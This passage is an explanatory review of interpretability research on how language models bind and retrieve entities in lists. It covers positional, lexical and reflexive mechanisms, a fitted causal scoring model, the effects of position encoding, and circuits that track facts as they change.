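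The researchers next used knockouts to test whether the query token must attend to the list. For questions that need a reflexive pointer, they blocked the query token's attention to its earlier mention and to the token right after that mention. Accuracy fell to 6%, with the strongest effect at layers 8 to 12. Blocking its attention to the other items in the group had no effect.

For lexical questions, they blocked the query token's attention to the correct answer, and accuracy was still 86% with the block at every layer. When they blocked its attention to every item in the list, accuracy was 90%. These results fit the idea that the name in the question is itself the lexical pointer, while a reflexive pointer has to come from the list.

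The drop to 6% probably overstates how much the model depends on the reflexive pointer alone. The model would also get the entity's group from the query token's earlier mention, so the same block may disable the positional mechanism. The swaps avoid this problem because they make each mechanism produce a different answer.

### Order and identity in the same attention head

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, found separate evidence for the positional and lexical mechanisms by looking inside attention heads. For lists of nine objects in boxes, they compared how a head's queries q and keys k vary together when a box matches the question and when it doesn't:

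ΔC = E[q kᵀ | match] − E[q kᵀ | no match]

E is an average over many prompts. Singular value decomposition of ΔC then gives the directions along which a match raises the head's score. The researchers usually found two or three such directions when "match" meant that the box had the same place in the list as the object in the question, and nine or ten when it meant that the box belonged with that particular object.

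They then swapped the components along these directions between the keys of the correct box and another box. In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping either the order or the identity component moved part of a head's attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping components along random directions had almost no effect. The experiment doesn't cover reflexive pointers, but it shows that a single head can use order and identity together to select a box.

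## How the three mechanisms combine and what changes the balance

When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional mechanism agree with the lexical or the reflexive one after a swap, Gemma-2-2B consistently gave the item they agreed on. To predict what happens when they disagree, the researchers wrote a causal model that gives every item in the list a score:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ(i_P)²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

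Here i is the item's place in the list, and i_P, i_L and i_R are the places that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to.

- The positional term is a bell curve that peaks at i_P, so the neighbours of i_P also score. The weight w_pos scales the curve and σ sets its width. With n groups in the list, σ = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ, which lets the curve be wide in the middle of the list and narrow at the ends.
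- The lexical term adds its weight to the item at i_L and nothing to any other item, because 1{i = i_L} equals 1 when i is i_L and 0 otherwise. The weight depends on the place.
- The reflexive term does the same for the item at i_R, with its own weights.

A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total.

In an invented case with 20 groups, w_pos is 20, σ is 2 and i_P is 10. The curve's peak height is 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.2, so the positional target, item 10, scores about 4.0. A lexical weight of 3 at item 14, plus a small contribution from the positional curve, gives about 3.5. A reflexive weight of 5 at item 5, plus a smaller positional contribution, gives about 5.2. The reflexive target therefore scores highest, but it gets only about 47% of the probability, while items 9 to 11 share about 32%. If σ is 0.5, as it might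 be near the end of a list, the peak is four times as high. The positional target then scores about 16 and is chosen almost every time.

### How well the formula fits

Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the formula to Gemma-2-2B on the music task. With 20 groups, there are 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R. They ran 150 interventions for each combination and averaged the model's probabilities for the 20 candidate answers. They used 70% of these averaged distributions to learn the formula's 44 numbers (20 lexical weights, 20 reflexive weights, w_pos and the three numbers that set σ), and split the rest between validation and testing.

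They scored the fit by Jensen-Shannon similarity. For distributions P and Q with average M, this is

1 − ½ KL(P‖M) − ½ KL(Q‖M)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. With logarithms in base 2, identical distributions score 1 and distributions with no overlap score 0.

| Version of the formula | Target first in group | Target second | Target third |
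|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Blurred position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| All three, but with exact position | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| No positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Uniform guess | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages 0.95, against 0.44 for exact position alone and 0.50 for a uniform guess. Exact position does worse than guessing because it puts all the probability on one item and gets no credit for near misses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use it to represent the earlier view that models retrieve by position, but that view doesn't require position to be exact. Blurring the position alone raises the average from 0.44 to 0.76, while keeping it exact and adding the lexical and reflexive terms raises it to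 0.85.

Dropping the lexical term barely lowers the score when the target is first in its group, and dropping the reflexive term lowers it only a little when the target is last. Both findings are consistent with the swap results. The full formula also scored 0.92 to 0.95 for Gemma-2-2B on a sports task and for Qwen2.5-7B on both tasks.

The paper's abstract describes this result as "95% agreement". This figure measures the similarity between averaged distributions, not the share of individual answers that the formula predicts. If the network gave item 5 in half of its runs and item 10 in the other half, a formula that always assigned 50% to each would score a perfect 1 without predicting which item the network gave in any run. The comparison also ignores any word that isn't one of the 20 candidates.

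The formula only adds terms, but the network's mechanisms also affect each other. When the lexical target was near the positional one, the lexical contribution grew and the positional one shrank. The reflexive mechanism suppressed the lexical one when their targets were close. The high similarity suggests that these effects are small on average.

### Why position blurs

Lee and colleagues show how order and identity add up inside one attention head. A head's score for a token is a dot product, so splitting the query into an order part, an identity part and a remainder also splits the score into three numbers. In an example from Llama-3.1-8B, the identity part contributed more than the order part. Each part also gave some score to a wrong box, and part of the total remained unexplained. The three numbers must add up to the score, so the split doesn't confirm the formula. Their experiments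 swapping the order and identity components are better evidence.

They also found that as the list gets longer, the number of directions that represent order in a head levels off. If a head has only two or three such directions, a longer list means more positions in the same space, which may be why neighbouring positions become harder to tell apart.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) gives a similar explanation. Zhou used lists of facts such as "Alice eats the apple" and measured how the last token's vector changes when the question switches from one fact to another. Adding the average change to a question about a new list of four facts, with new names and foods, made Qwen2.5-7B answer from the intended fact in 84% of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 54% and Llama-3.1-8B in 36%. Random changes of the same length almost never worked. The codes for later facts crowd together, so a little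 noise can move a vector closer to a neighbour's code, which corresponds to a larger σ in the formula.

Zhou's results also indicate that the model counts facts rather than names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. For questions about people like Carol, the vector was closer to the code for the fact's place than to that for the name's place in 96% to 99% of cases.

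Zhou concludes that models represent the fact being asked about by its order of mention, not by the name in the question. This doesn't rule out the lexical mechanism, because the transfer tests used four facts, and position works much better on short lists than on long ones. The lower success rates in Gemma and Llama could also mean that other mechanisms are involved.

### Adding text between the groups

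The padded short lists were only as long as an ordinary list of 20 groups. To test much longer inputs, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote 1,000 filler sentences that contain nothing to bind, such as "this is a known fact", and put up to 500 tokens of filler in each gap between groups. They tested Gemma-2-2B on the box task.

The mixture of mechanisms changed little until the text was about ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the shares of positional and unclassified answers rose slightly. At about 10,000 tokens, the model had almost no usable positional information for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. Positional information remained stronger in the second half.

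Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could explain the "lost in the middle" effect, in which language models use information from the middle of a long text less well than information near either end. The match is only partial, because positional information blurred from the second group onward, not just around the middle. The test also measured which mechanism determined the model's answer after a swap, not how often the model answers correctly.

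*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) offers a more general explanation. It derives the effect mathematically from the structure of deep transformers that read from left to right, and concludes that changing the position encoding does not address the cause. It also found that the dip in the middle became relatively deeper over the first 100 training steps. Both explanations could be right, since a general weakness in the middle would also make it harder to retrieve a bound item there.

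### Position encoding and the positional ratio

The models in the original study all use rotary position encoding, or RoPE, in the same way in every layer. RoPE rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the dot product of a query and a key reflects how far apart their tokens are. Many newer models are hybrids that vary the encoding between layers, for instance by leaving it out of some.

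Enouen and Galhotra compared 13 models that use uniform RoPE with nine hybrids on 29 tasks. These are the original ten tasks, counted once for each possible target: nine tasks have three possible targets and the box task has two. For each model they calculated a positional ratio,

r_pos = P / (L + R)

where P, L and R are the numbers of answers that match the positional, lexical and reflexive predictions.

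| Model family | Position encoding | Positional ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Uniform RoPE | 0.82 to 1.85 |
| Llama-3.1 | Uniform RoPE | 0.59 to 1.05 |
| Gemma-2 | Uniform RoPE | 0.65 to 0.98 |
| Qwen3 | Uniform RoPE | 0.72 to 0.92 |
| Command R7B | RoPE in some layers, none in others | 0.53 |
| SmolLM3-3B | RoPE in some layers, none in others | 0.49 |
| Gemma-3 | RoPE with two different settings | 0.34 to 0.48 |
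| Gemma-4 | RoPE in some layers, partial RoPE in others | 0.28 to 0.38 |

Every uniform model has a higher ratio than every hybrid. The positional mechanism is the most common in all 13 uniform models, while either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism leads in all nine hybrids. But the gap between the closest uniform and hybrid models is small, and the split holds in the pooled results but not on every task. It also depends on defining "hybrid" broadly enough to include Gemma-3, which uses RoPE in every layer.

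Most of the uniform models have ratios below 1, which means lexical and reflexive answers together outnumber positional ones. The ratio probably understates the role of the positional mechanism, because it leaves out near misses.

These models also differ in size, training data and much else. For a controlled comparison, Enouen and Galhotra used three models with 665 million parameters that Qiao and colleagues had trained with the same settings. One has full attention and RoPE in every layer. The other two alternate full-attention layers with local layers, in which a token can attend only within a window of 128 tokens. One of these two keeps RoPE everywhere, and the other removes it from the full-attention layers. The table gives results on the box task after training on texts of up to 16,000 tokens:

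| Design | Positional answers | Lexical answers | Positional ratio | Probe for place in list | Probe for bound object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention, RoPE everywhere | 17.6% | 56.6% | 0.30 | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| Local layers, RoPE everywhere | 19.4% | 46.6% | 0.40 | 91.6% | 98.8% |
| Local layers, RoPE only there | 10.0% | 68.6% | 0.14 | 82.7% | 99.4% |

Adding local layers didn't lower the ratio, but also removing RoPE from the full-attention layers did. After further training on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, the ratio was 0.26 without local layers, 0.27 with them, and 0.13 when RoPE was also removed. All three are low because the box task favours lexical retrieval, so they aren't comparable with the pooled ratios above.

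The probes are simple classifiers that read information from the vector at each box's letter. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the third design has trouble forming ordering IDs because the layers with RoPE attend to only a short stretch of text, while the layers that attend to all of it get no explicit position information. The probe results fit this, although 83% accuracy means much of the order information is still there. If the explanation is right, smaller windows should produce a stronger shift, but they haven't tested this.

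### Gains and losses in long texts

Enouen and Galhotra also ran the three models on RULER, a set of 13 tests that includes finding facts in long texts. At 16,000 tokens, the model without RoPE in its full-attention layers scored 58.3 overall, compared with 47.1 for the model with RoPE and full attention in every layer. The largest gains were on tests that require finding several items. The score rose from 35.0 to 80.8 when one key had several values, and from 35.0 to 85.7 when the question included several keys. But it fell from 91.2 to 78.0 on a test where the model had to pick out one key among others.

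To look at this loss more closely, they hid four numbers in a long text, labelled each with a four-word key such as "daughter-others-prop-sudo", and asked for one of them. These are the percentages of correct answers at 16,000 tokens:

| Words shared by the keys | Full attention, RoPE everywhere | Local layers, RoPE everywhere | Local layers, RoPE only there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.0 | 92.6 | 88.2 |
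| 1 | 90.8 | 80.4 | 73.0 |
| 2 | 84.6 | 75.4 | 57.4 |
| 3 | 70.8 | 60.2 | 52.6 |

Enouen and Galhotra's explanation is that lexical and reflexive retrieval are good at finding relevant content but worse at telling similar keys apart. However, the model with local layers and RoPE everywhere also does worse than the full-attention model, although it doesn't rely less on position. They reply that this model fails differently. At 32,000 tokens, about half of its errors contained none of the four numbers, while 82% to 94% of the errors in the model with the least RoPE gave the number for a wrong key.

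However, 76% to 94% of the full-attention model's errors were also of that kind, so the type of error doesn't identify a model that relies less on position. With only one trained model per design, the experiment shows that the mechanisms and performance changed together, but not that one change caused the other.

Models that replace many of their attention layers with recurrent ones don't fit the pattern neatly either. Granite-4.0-H 1B has no position encoding in its attention layers, yet its pooled ratio is 0.60, higher than that of any of the nine hybrids. In Granite and RecurrentGemma 2B, nearly half of the answers matched none of the three mechanisms. Enouen and Galhotra leave open whether these models use some other mechanism.

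### Several relations and changing facts

When a text gives several facts about each person, a model needs more than a single position in a list to find the right one. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui used sentences like "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm". Both cities belong to Sean's group, so the model can't use the group's position to choose between them.

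In the middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, they found that the vectors for such cities form a rough grid. One direction corresponds to the person the city is linked to, and the other to the relation, such as being born or living there. Moving a vector one step along either direction lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the answer in the next cell.

So the positional mechanism may need two coordinates in such texts. The relation coordinate reflects meaning as well as order, because relations with similar meanings have similar codes. The researchers asked for answers by analogy, as in "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", to keep the models from just matching the wording. They didn't test how the two coordinates interact with lexical or reflexive retrieval.

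Facts that change cause a different problem. Suppose Box R contains a rabbit and Box S contains a sock, and the text then says to swap their contents. If the question is what Box R contains, the box's name and its original position both lead to the rabbit, which is now wrong.

In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, Oh and Demberg (2026) found evidence that Gemma-2-9B leaves the original bindings in place and redirects the pointer when it answers. Information about the sock reached the last token from its first mention in the text, not through an updated record for Box R. Only 38 of the model's 672 attention heads were needed to answer 89% of the questions correctly, compared with 34% for random sets of 38 heads.

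One set of these heads determines which position in the text the model attends to. Oh and Demberg replaced the set's attention pattern with the pattern from a text whose answer was in the first group. This raised the score of "rabbit", the first item in the original text, by 6.79. In a control where the two texts differed only in their objects, the same replacement raised the score of the other text's answer by only 0.26. The attention pattern therefore carried information about the answer's position, not about which object it was.

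Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* that models gather the relevant changes once the question appears, instead of updating every box as they read. Oh and Demberg found similar circuits in three other Gemma and Llama models. Most of their tests involve one swap among three boxes, so it is unclear whether the same redirection works after a long series of changes.
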